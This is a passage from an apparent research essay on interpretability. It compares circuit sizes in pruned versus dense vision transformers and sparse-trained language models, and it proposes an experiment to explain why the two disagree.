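Sorting the images inflated the difference between the dense model and the heavily pruned ones, because it made the dense model's masks smaller and less faithful but hardly affected the pruned models. Using real activations instead of averages nearly removed this difference, probably because models with 90% of their weights removed work poorly with averaged activations and need more intact nodes to compensate.

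The effect of pruning also depends on the objective. For circuits that had to distinguish among all 1,000 classes, 90% pruning more than doubled the shared core, to 25.0% of the nodes. For circuits that each only had to separate one class from the rest, the core grew by less than half a percentage point.

The evidence that circuits grow slightly is therefore weaker than the evidence that they don't shrink much. Under two of the alternatives in the table, the pruned circuits appear smaller than the dense ones, but both intervals include zero. For the distilled 70% model, the growth persists with activations from other images (+1.09 points) but disappears without the clamp (−0.18).

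### Why language and vision might disagree

Zhang suggests that the timing of sparsity may matter. A model trained with few connections has to learn a computation that fits them, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation that already exists. Two further epochs may be too few to reorganise it. This is plausible, but the experiments differ in other ways. Gao and colleagues kept as few as one weight in 1,000, compared with one in ten for Zhang's sparsest models. They also found that widening a model without adding nonzero weights improved both its ability and its interpretability, and pruning leaves the width unchanged.

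Sparse training may not be the only way to get compact circuits. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) starts from dense language models, including GPT-2 and Qwen3.5-27B, and approximates a weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx W_{\mathrm{write}}\,W_{\mathrm{read}}$$

Each row of $W_{\mathrm{read}}$ defines a new unit that reads from a few inputs, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{write}}$ sends the unit's value to a few outputs. A unit with four inputs and five outputs contributes to 20 entries of $W$ but has only nine connections to explain. Researchers can ablate the unit like any other node.

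At matched fidelity, these units gave a better trade-off between circuit cost and quality than learned sparse replacements. Comparisons with other factorisations, including an exact singular value decomposition, separate the effect of sparse connections from the effect of factorisation alone. The results suggest that the choice of units matters, and pruning doesn't change the units because it only removes connections between the original neurons. The results don't give a figure comparable with the 16-fold reduction, because the main comparison is with other sparse replacements.

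The difference between counting edges and counting nodes could explain much of the disagreement, since the 16-fold figure refers to edges and Zhang's main result to nodes. Task difficulty could also matter. Closing a string requires one fact from earlier in the text, while recognising a zebra from any angle may require many kinds of evidence. A circuit that uses many kinds of evidence would stay large however few weights each neuron has.

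Finally, vision models may represent information differently from language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons in language models give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. In vision transformers, Kim and colleagues found that learned features made much more faithful circuits than neurons did. If individual neurons are less useful units in vision, removing weights between them may simplify circuits less. But the two studies used different measures, so this is only a possibility.

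### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most informative experiment would compare three vision transformers of similar accuracy: a dense one, one pruned after training, and one trained with sparse weights from the start. The two sparse models should have the same width and the same number of nonzero weights. Researchers would extract circuits from all three for ImageNet classes and for a simple task, such as telling whether a line slopes left or right. They would use the same clamp and matched kappa, then count the nodes and edges in each circuit.

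| Result | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| Only the model trained sparse has circuits with fewer nodes | Timing of sparsity |
| Both sparse models have circuits with fewer edges but as many nodes | Choice of what to count |
| The model trained sparse has smaller circuits for sloping lines but not for classes | Difficulty of the task |
| The model trained sparse has no smaller circuits for either task, by either count | A difference between vision and language |

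The last result would need a matching experiment on language, with a dense Python model pruned after training and tested on Gao and colleagues' 20 tasks. If pruning reduced the number of nodes there too, timing could not be the main explanation. Because sparse training takes a lot of compute, a small vision transformer is the sensible place to start. Counting nodes in the language circuits would take even less compute, because Gao and colleagues have released the circuits from their sparse models and only the dense comparison models would need new searches.
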